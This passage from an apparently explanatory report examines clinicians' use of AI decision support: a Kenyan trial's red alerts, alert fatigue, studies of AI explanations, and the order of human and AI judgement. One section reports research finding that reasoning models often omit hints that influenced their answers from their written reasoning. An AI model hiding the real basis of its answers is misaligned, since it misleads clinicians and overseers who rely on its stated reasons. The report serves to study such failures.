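| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
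| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The failure rate is a fifth lower with AI in each clinic, but it is higher with AI in the combined figures because most of the AI patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The trial's patients were spread unevenly in this way. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 were in the AI group and 24 in the control group, whereas at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Differences between clinics and between officers are therefore a likely reason for the change of direction, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate.

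But it doesn't show that AI helped, because the interval from 0.55 to 1.08 includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. The crude figure doesn't show harm either, since a rough interval around it, ignoring the grouping of patients by officer, runs from 0.81 to 1.43. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

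The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The groups may also have looked alike because some officers in the control group kept habits they had learned from AI Consult. The 2025 study ended in the same network on 18 April, so some of them had probably worked with the tool until days before the trial.

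Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, though they add that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the control group had 17, and reviewers attributed none of them to AI.

#### Better notes and treatment plans

An expert panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan (p < 0.001 for all three). The panel didn't know which officers had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

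This fits the 2025 study and has the same weakness. Officers could copy parts of the AI's advice into the record, so a panel that rates the record is partly rating the AI's own text. Prescriptions are harder to improve by writing more, and the trial found little change in them. Officers gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with AI and 79% without, and the correct use of antibiotics didn't differ detectably (adjusted odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). These subgroups were small, with 315 feverish patients in all, so the trial could have missed a real change. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

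Better decisions might also leave patients no better off in the short run. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's statement that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. An officer who stops prescribing useless antibiotics for colds is treating patients better, but they would recover from their colds in either case.

### A thousand red alerts

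The clearest evidence on declined advice comes from 1,000 red alerts that the trial's expert panel reviewed. The panel rated the AI's advice and the officer's response to it, and judged whether that response was justified.

| Question | Answer | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely | 494 (49.4%) |
| | Mostly | 424 (42.4%) |
| | Neutral | 40 (4.0%) |
| | Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 (3.1%) |
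| | Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 (1.1%) |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully | 195 (19.5%) |
| | Partly | 573 (57.3%) |
| | Not at all | 232 (23.2%) |
| Was the officer's choice justified? | Yes | 284 (28.4%) |
| | No | 716 (71.6%) |

The advice was definitely or mostly good in 918 cases (91.8%), but officers followed only 195 pieces in full. Even if all 195 were good, officers left at least 723 pieces of good advice wholly or partly unused. They refused 232 pieces completely. Only 82 alerts fell below "mostly" safe, so at least 150 of those refusals were of good advice, and officers can't have been refusing mainly to guard against bad advice.

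The panel's verdict on the officers supports the same conclusion. The officers departed from the advice, wholly or in part, 805 times. Even if the panel faulted every officer who followed the advice in full, it must have judged at least 521 of those departures unjustified.

Letting people refuse advice freely therefore has a drawback. The officers had the right to say no and the practical means to do so, but by the panel's standard they mostly used that right badly. Requiring people to look at advice evidently doesn't ensure that they use it well.

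How much this harmed patients is much less clear, because the panel judged decisions and the review doesn't link its verdicts to each patient's outcome. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, so most of the "unjustified" choices can't have led to a failure within two weeks. Some red alerts concerned gaps in the record, which an officer might reasonably leave until the queue is shorter. Following only part of the advice may also have been enough, for instance if the officer stopped a dangerous drug but skipped a test that would have changed nothing.

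The officer may have known things the panel didn't. A patient may be unable to pay for a test or may refuse an injection, and if nobody records this, a sensible decision looks like negligence. The same panel also rated the advice and the officer's decision not to follow it. Reviewers who have just called advice appropriate will probably be harder to convince that ignoring it was also justified.

The review also cannot show what would have happened under a stricter rule, because all the officers with AI were free to decline its suggestions. No group had to give a reason or consult a colleague first.

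### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue may be one reason so much advice goes unused. Clinicians who see many warnings of little value begin to dismiss them without considering each one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that could have prevented harm. It reports that override rates for conventional medication alerts can exceed 90%.

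Override rates vary widely between alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) counted 742 overrides in 1,243 appearances of an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease, or 59.6%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found a rate of 37% for alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes. The rate for these painkiller alerts was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine.

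Clinicians can have good reasons to override an alert, so these rates should not be read as measures of fatigue. The most common reason for overriding the blood-pressure alert was that the clinician would repeat the measurement, which is sensible before changing treatment. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. Sometimes the alert itself is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that responded to a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list, regardless of why the patient was in hospital, and gave the nurse no action to take.

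Some evidence suggests that a high volume of alerts is itself harmful. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But some of the data were self-reported at a single point in time, and nurses on busy wards may receive more alerts and be more tired for other reasons.

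AI Consult was meant to avoid the problem by interrupting only for red alerts. But in the 2025 study, 35% to 45% of the AI group's visits produced a red alert at the first check of at least one category. A clinician with that group's median of 395 visits would have seen red alerts in roughly 140 to 180 of them within eleven weeks.

Some clinicians complained of alert fatigue in the study's survey. One reported red signals for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient "vomits everything" and couldn't keep any medicine down. A language model can read free text, so it could have recognised this exception where a fixed rule would not, but in this case it didn't. Clinicians who repeatedly see an alert like this have good reason to stop reading it.

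### Stronger prompts or more freedom

A clinic that wants to make red alerts harder to decline could require a written reason, ask a senior colleague to confirm the refusal, or rank its clinicians as Penda did.

The panel's figures are the best argument for more pressure. Among the 1,000 red alerts, 918 pieces of advice were good and 42 were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If pressure made officers more likely to accept both kinds by the same amount, they would accept about 22 more pieces of good advice for each additional piece of bad advice. Patients would then gain on balance unless the average piece of bad advice did over 22 times as much harm as the average piece of good advice did good.

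Two deaths in the 2025 study illustrate the argument. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without AI. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after red alerts had recommended oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The clinician may never have seen them, because in those early weeks the alerts weren't reliably visible and Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements. Korom and colleagues report that reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. A stronger prompt would have helped the infant only if the clinician had seen the alert and dismissed it.

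However, pressure to accept suggestions discourages correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Korom and colleagues measured how often the physicians found errors in visits that ended on each colour, counting both groups. When the diagnosis was still red at the end, the physicians found a diagnostic error 46.2% of the time. More than half of those diagnoses were therefore acceptable, but a clinician who had stood by one would still have dropped in Penda's ranking. Treatment plans that ended on red had an error rate of 68.1%, so nearly a third were acceptable. Of the treatment plans that ended on green, 33.6% still contained an error, and a clinic that teaches its staff to aim for green may lead them to stop thinking once they get it.

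There is also evidence that clinicians don't filter out bad advice well. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the earlier, on-request version. Reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of those (58%). They followed only 22% of the beneficial advice. If clinicians accept bad advice more readily than good, pressing them to accept more advice looks dangerous, and the assumption behind the 22-to-1 calculation is wrong.

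It would be too quick a conclusion, though, to say that clinicians prefer bad advice.

 

Many of the cases with major safety concerns were judgement calls, and most involved the AI endorsing or failing to correct something already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" such advice by carrying on as planned, whereas adopting beneficial advice usually means changing the plan. The 58% and 22% figures may therefore reflect reluctance to change a plan more than an inability to tell good advice from bad. If so, a stronger prompt targets the right problem, but it won't help when the AI has approved a wrong plan, because no alert appears.

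Requiring clinicians to give a reason for declining is the mildest form of pressure. It takes a few seconds and lets them record information the software lacked, such as the vomiting. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this requirement among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue, along with sorting alerts by severity and using software that learns from each prescriber's responses which alerts to suppress. Single-site studies have found each of these feasible. However, software that learns from a clinician who ignores good warnings may stop showing them to her.

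Someone also needs to review the reasons clinicians give for declining a suggestion. Clinicians who overrode the blood-pressure alert had to pick a reason from a list, and many promised to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Unless somebody checks whether they did, requiring a reason only makes the alert slower to dismiss.

Pressure on clinicians is most justified for the few alerts where delay could kill and the advice is nearly always right, such as giving oxygen to an infant with low readings. For the other red alerts, a high share of the decisions left in red were acceptable, which is a reason to let clinicians refuse without penalty. A clinic could still review a sample of refusals and coach clinicians on those the reviewers find unjustified. That takes more work than counting red signals, but the clinician who was right about the injections wouldn't drop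 in the ranking for refusing.

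## What a rationale lets a clinician check

Each red alert in AI Consult comes with a reason. If a patient is vomiting and the reason given is that tablets would do instead of an injection, the clinician can see that the software has not accounted for the vomiting. She could not tell this from a red light alone. But she has to read the reason, compare it with the patient's condition and decide whether it holds.

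A rationale is more useful the more it lets a clinician check and the less time the check takes. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. If checking takes longer than working out the case unaided, the clinician has little reason to check.

### Five kinds of rationale

The table applies five common kinds to Ruth, who arrived breathless and with swollen ankles.

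| Rationale | What the officer might see | What he could check | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map or feature weights | Coloured areas on her chest X-ray, or a list that gives most weight to her ankles | Whether the software used relevant parts of the image or record | Seconds to look at, longer to interpret |
| Written reasons | A paragraph linking her findings to heart failure | Whether she has those findings and whether they point to heart failure | Under a minute to read, plus any search of her record |
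| Linked sources | A passage from a treatment guideline | Whether the passage supports the proposal and covers a patient like her | One to two minutes if the relevant sentences are highlighted |
| Stated confidence | "Heart failure, 80%" | Nothing about Ruth, only how often such figures were right for past patients | A second to read, months of records to check |
| Arguments for and against several options | The evidence for and against heart failure and kidney disease | Whether each finding is real and whether one is missing | About a minute to read, plus any search or test |

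These times are estimates. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), clinicians spent 19.6 seconds on an ultrasound image with an explanation and 17.2 seconds without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians given linked sources had 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or 75 to 113 seconds each. That included first answering each question unaided, but software had already highlighted the relevant sentences in the passages. An officer who has to find the right page of a guideline would need longer, and if he has four minutes for Ruth, even a two-minute check would take half of that time.

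A rationale is quickest to check when it points to exact words in the record. If a safety flag on a crisis line quotes the client's sentence about saving up his tablets, the counsellor can confirm the quote at a glance.

Heat maps show which areas of an image affect the software's answer, but not what it found there. Feature weights, such as SHAP values, divide a prediction among the inputs. For example, swollen ankles might add 0.3 to the score and a normal temperature subtract 0.1. According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, many health professionals found SHAP values and visualisations hard to interpret. Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction, a problem that *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* explored with critical-care clinicians in Australia.

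Stated confidence is the hardest rationale to verify, though it is the easiest to read. A figure of 80% is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 patients given it turn out to have heart failure. A hospital can test that against its records, but the officer can't test it from Ruth's case alone.

### Help and persuasion

Under the accuracy formula given earlier, a rationale helps if it makes clinicians more likely to accept right advice or to reject wrong advice. If it raises acceptance of both equally, it persuades clinicians without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

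The last two columns of the table show how many of 1,000 yes-or-no cases the clinician from the earlier example gets right, first with an AI that is 90% accurate and then with one that is 40% accurate.

| Effect of the rationale | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | AI 90% accurate | AI 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 95% | 30% | 885 | 560 |
| Right advice is easier to accept | 98% | 30% | 912 | 572 |
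| Wrong advice is easier to reject | 95% | 50% | 905 | 680 |
| All advice is more persuasive | 98% | 27% | 909 | 554 |

With the better AI, a purely persuasive rationale adds 24 right answers, compared with 20 for a rationale that exposes errors. But a note that the software is usually right could have produced the same gain as the persuasive rationale. With the worse AI, the persuasive rationale reduces the clinician's right answers by 6, while the one that exposes errors adds 120. An AI that is accurate overall may be as inaccurate as the worse AI for one group of patients, and a persuasive rationale wouldn't warn her when she sees one of them.

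A rise in total accuracy doesn't show that anyone checked the advice. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, as would be expected if they made advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

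Explanations can help people accept an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw its written reasons agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, the highest rates of the four conditions. Together these rates give an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725, which matches the 72.5% the study reports. Participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its stated probabilities scored 47.0%.

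A likely reason for this success is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can compare each step with the text. The officer can't check the software's reasoning about Ruth this way, because the finding that would refute it may not be in her record yet.

### Heat maps and biased software

The best-known clinical trial of explanations ran from April 2022 to January 2023, before language models spread in hospitals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. All saw an AI's predictions for six cases, and a randomly chosen half also saw an explanation in the form of a heat map on the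 chest X-ray. For three of those cases, the researchers had deliberately biased the AI, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

Clinicians alone were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps thus appeared to recover 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect.

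The result is striking because the heat maps displayed the fault. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. In another example, from Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), an AI biased to find heart failure in overweight people highlighted body fat. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what such an explanation communicates. A clinician who sees a red patch over a rib may well assume that the software has found something in the lung behind it.

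A newer form of image explanation has not clearly done better. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The software explained its estimates by showing similar parts of images from its training data. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the software's estimate, and then to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation (p = 0.6 for the second step). With only ten participants, who all went through the stages in the same order, the study can't rule out a modest benefit. The clinicians also clearly reacted very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. One clinician's agreement with the software rose from 49% to 98% once explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

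### Written reasons

A written explanation is easier to understand than a heat map, but a language model can write one for almost any conclusion. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a list of a patient's complaints and the diagnosis in the record, and told it to explain why the diagnosis fit the complaints. Three experienced doctors then judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, first with the explanation and later without it. The table counts their answers for the roughly 475 diagnoses they judged both ways.

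| Diagnoses accepted | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the explanation | 426 | 397 | 455 |
| Without it | 399 | 378 | 414 |
| Only with the explanation | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Only without it | 11 | 17 | 7 |

Judgements where a doctor agreed with the diagnosis only when it was explained far outnumbered those where a doctor agreed only when it wasn't, and the increase in agreement was statistically significant for each of the three doctors. Some of the extra agreement may have been correct, because the diagnoses came from the treating doctors, who had more information than the complaints alone. All three doctors saw the explained version first, so a change in their standards over time could have contributed to the increase.

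In a later stage of the study, Umerenkov and colleagues had another model predict a diagnosis from the complaints alone, and its answer matched the treating doctor's in only 131 of 500 cases. The three doctors also accepted between 89% and 97% of these diagnoses when each came with a new explanation. By subtraction, even the strictest doctor accepted two different diagnoses for the same complaints in at least 244 cases. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since several hypotheses can be valid early on, but it means that a plausible explanation did little to show which diagnosis was right.

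The explanations also contained errors. At least two doctors found fault with 5% of the explanations for the treating doctors' diagnoses, and at least one doctor found fault with 30%. A medically trained member of the research team re-examined 40 faulty explanations and found that 24 included symptoms the patient had never reported. The doctors had identified this problem in their comments on only 12. An invented symptom should be the easiest error to catch, because the doctors had the patient's complaints to compare it with.

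#### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared output formats using a newer model, GPT-4. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 published cases.

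Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but their figures on how often the radiologists' answers matched the AI's do little to support this.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right reasons | Right diagnosis, wrong reasons | Wrong diagnosis, wrong reasons |
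|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five (first entry) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed it about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis (30.4% against 30.6%). The two formats differed most when the diagnosis was right but the reasons were wrong, and in those cases radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons agreed with the AI more often. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis themselves and ignored the faulty reasoning, or the length of the argument may have convinced them, but neither would count as catching an error. Each category with wrong reasons also included only a few cases.

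Part of the gain came from more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format (p = 0.016). But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit among the cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. They fairly point out that this comparison drops the cases in which AI made the most difference, but those are also the cases in which the effects of format and advice quality are hardest to separate.

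### Linked sources

A cited source lets the clinician check the AI's answer against something outside the AI. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after seeing CORA's answer and rating whether each passage supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

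The physicians' ratings of the passages went with a sharp difference in what they did next.

| What the physician did | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Started right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians accepted good advice more often, and bad advice far more often, when the passage shown with it seemed supportive. The cue had some value, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support and on 65.8% of the others. But it didn't let the physicians pick out CORA's errors reliably. In the 219 decisions counted in the table, either the physician or CORA was right at the start. The physicians ended up right in 141 of them, and would have been right in 171 if they had always followed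 CORA.

Chanda and colleagues think a passage can match the topic without establishing the answer. Suppose the software shows Ruth's officer a guideline that recommends diuretics for swelling in heart failure. The passage is genuine, relevant and correct, but it doesn't show whether she has heart failure. He could spend two minutes checking the link and become more confident in a diagnosis he never examined.

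The study can't prove that the passages caused this. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. The most alarming figure comes from only 23 decisions, and no group saw CORA's answers without sources. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

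Reviews of the wider research find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. This count can't establish an average effect because the explanations were very different and a tiny study counts as much as a large one. But the mixed results are reason not to assume that every explanation will help.

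Much research measures attitudes instead. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* compares methods on outcomes such as understandability, trust and preference. Work summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* suggests that explanations raise trust when they are clear and clinically relevant, and may lower it when confusing. But lower trust can be the right response. Two studies in the review of performance found that trust fell when the AI explained wrong advice.

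### Faithful reasons and checkable reasons

A rationale is faithful if it describes what produced the AI's answer. A language model's written reasons may be unfaithful even when every sentence is true, because they can leave out something that influenced the answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, warn against treating an elaborate rationale as evidence that the process behind a medical answer was sound.

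*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to models that write out their reasoning before answering. One such hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The results show that such omissions can be common, but the percentages may not carry over to current medical software, because both models date from early 2025 and the questions weren't clinical decisions.

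In a clinic, the hint might be a colleague's note. Suppose a nurse wrote "heart failure?" when Ruth arrived, and the software picked up the suggestion but gave only her ankles and her breathing as reasons. The officer would think two independent judgements agreed. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite evidence that explanations don't meaningfully reduce false confirmation, so he can't count on them to protect him from it.

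A reason is checkable if a clinician can compare it with the record, the patient or a reliable source. A reason can be faithful without being usefully checkable, and vice versa. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps pointed to what the biased AI was using, but few clinicians could tell from a coloured patch why they should doubt it. The warning that Ruth's last kidney test is fourteen months old may have played no part in the software's answer, but the officer can still confirm the date in Ruth's record and order a new test.

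At the bedside, the officer mainly needs reasons he can check, because he is deciding about Ruth's care. Reasons that faithfully describe how the software reached its suggestion matter more to the people who investigate it, for example to find out whether it gives too much weight to a patient's age. An officer can't do that investigation between patients.

Even reasons that a clinician can check may mislead, because somebody chooses which ones to include. GPT-3.5 explained whatever diagnosis Umerenkov and colleagues gave it. The software could likewise list four true findings that favour heart failure and omit the protein in Ruth's urine, and the officer would find every statement correct. To protect Ruth, the rationale must also include the evidence against the proposal.

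### Whether testing makes explanations unnecessary

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that clinicians should not rely on explanations to judge individual predictions. A heat map leaves the clinician to work out why a highlighted area matters, and people tend to assume that the model used the same features they would have used. The explanation is also usually an approximation with errors of its own, so the clinician has to question both the explanation and the prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing the model thoroughly on patients from the hospital where it was developed and from elsewhere. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults in a model.

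Medicine has a precedent for this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Nicolson and colleagues cite the recommendation for more testing among their grounds for doubting that healthcare needs explainable AI, and the trials since 2021 have mostly strengthened the case against heat maps. (Whether the law requires an explanation anyway is a separate question.)

Testing a tool on a population doesn't settle what to do for one patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues note that a tool may improve accuracy across a population, but someone must still interpret whether and how its output applies to a particular patient. Suppose a trial finds that software for breathless patients is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It might be right for 828 of the 900 patients with a recent kidney test (92%) but only 72 of the 100 without one (72%). The overall accuracy would be 90%, but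 that figure wouldn't apply to Ruth.

The reply is correct that the officer needs to know something about Ruth, but an explanation won't necessarily supply it. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, note that an explanation may persuade while providing little evidence that the prediction is dependable. In the example, the 72% figure comes from testing. The rationale adds one checkable fact, the age of the kidney test, and the officer can tell from it that this figure applies to Ruth. He would use the wrong figure if he didn't know this fact, but he needs the testing to know how much the fact matters.

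Ghassemi and colleagues are right that explanations can't replace testing, and a service that has to choose between them should pay for testing first. After that, a short list of facts about the patient that are known to make the software less reliable would be more useful than a long account of its reasoning.

### Evidence for several options

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which helps a person weigh hypotheses without recommending one. Ruth's officer would choose the possibilities to consider, perhaps heart failure and kidney disease, and the software would list the evidence for and against each. Her breathlessness fits both, while the protein in her urine favours kidney disease. Her kidney test is old, so he could repeat it. He would still have to reach the diagnosis himself rather than approve one from the software.

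In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) use a courtroom model in which contrastive explanations set out the case for competing answers and the clinician acts as judge. This directly addresses the problem of selection, because a finding left out of the case for one answer can be used in the case for another. It works only if both cases are accurate, and a language model that can defend any diagnosis may make a poor one look as strong as a good one.

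There is little clinical evidence for these designs. In *Never Tell Me the Odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists to look for fractures in X-rays of the spine. The software showed them similar earlier cases, some with a fracture and some without, but gave no diagnosis. The orthopaedists became more confident in their final diagnoses, but their accuracy did not improve notably, so the added confidence is hard to count as a benefit.

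The ranked lists in the radiology trial raise a concern about Miller's similar design. Radiologists agreed with a wrong first entry 80.0% of the time when its justification was also wrong, compared with 30.6% for a wrong plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth possibility. However, the lists put the AI's preferred diagnosis first and argued for each entry, whereas Miller's design would not prefer any diagnosis and would include the evidence against each. The AI's first answer was also wrong in seven cases with the lists and five with the plain diagnosis, so the two groups didn't face the same errors.

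*Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians found comparisons of alternative treatments particularly persuasive. By the test used here, that is a good sign only if the comparisons are less persuasive when they favour the wrong treatment.

Withholding the recommendation also has drawbacks. Suppose that a clinician who is right in 80% of cases alone is right in 85% with a balanced list of evidence. She improves and still makes the judgement herself, but in the earlier example she reached 88.5% with an AI that simply gave its answer. Using the list instead would therefore mean 35 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. She would also spend longer on each patient while others wait.

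The balance changes when the software's accuracy is low or unknown, because there is then not as much good advice to lose. It also changes when the choice depends on the patient. A comparison of treatments for Ruth could list frequent trips to the toilet as a point against a diuretic, and the officer could check that point in a few seconds by asking her.

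## Whether the clinician judges before or after seeing the AI's answer

Ruth's officer could read the software's diagnosis as soon as he has entered her symptoms, or only after he has written down his own. The information is the same either way, but if he reads "heart failure" first, he may only look for reasons to accept or doubt it. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's judgements stay close to the first answer they see.

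| Order | What the officer does | What it is meant to protect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Reads the software's diagnosis and plan, then decides | Speed, and patients whose illness he wouldn't have thought of | He may never form a view of his own |
| Clinician first | Records his own diagnosis and plan, reads the software's, then keeps or changes his answer | His independent judgement | Time to write an answer for every patient, including the easy ones |
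| Pause or written reason | Reads the software's answer, then waits or writes why he accepts it before he can sign | The check between reading and signing | Delay and irritation, and the software has already influenced him |

Cognitive forcing refers to designs that make people think before they can accept advice, such as requiring them to record their own answer first or pause before accepting. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation.

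Some doctors already recommend that clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In an essay, Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University team's test of software that looks for swelling and small bleeds in brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. Expert radiologists found more of these spots with the software, but it also raised false alarms, and the team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully before consulting the software. The advice is sensible, but neither finding comes from a comparison of the two orders.

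### What a first answer adds

Suppose the clinician from the earlier example, who is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, writes down her answer before seeing that of an AI that is right in 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated,

share of cases in which they disagree = (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.26.

In 1,000 cases, the clinician and the AI disagree 260 times. She is right in 80 of those cases and the AI in 180. In another 20 cases they make the same mistake, so she gets no warning. Her written answer therefore narrows the search for the AI's errors, because 80 of its 100 errors are among the 260 disagreements.

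Writing her answer down before seeing the AI's ensures that the clinician notices when the two disagree. She might miss the disagreement if she read the AI's answer first and found it plausible. She still has to work out who is right, and writing her answer down first doesn't give her that skill.

### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. They gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Nearly all the doctors practised internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Physicians marked each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group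 it came from.

The software was GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and could use the software's analysis from the start. In the clinician-first group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted the case and their answers into the software, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the software could also list where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed and briefly critique each diagnosis, and the doctors could ask it further questions.

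| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone. That appears to be the median of 89.5%, set beside means for the doctors.)

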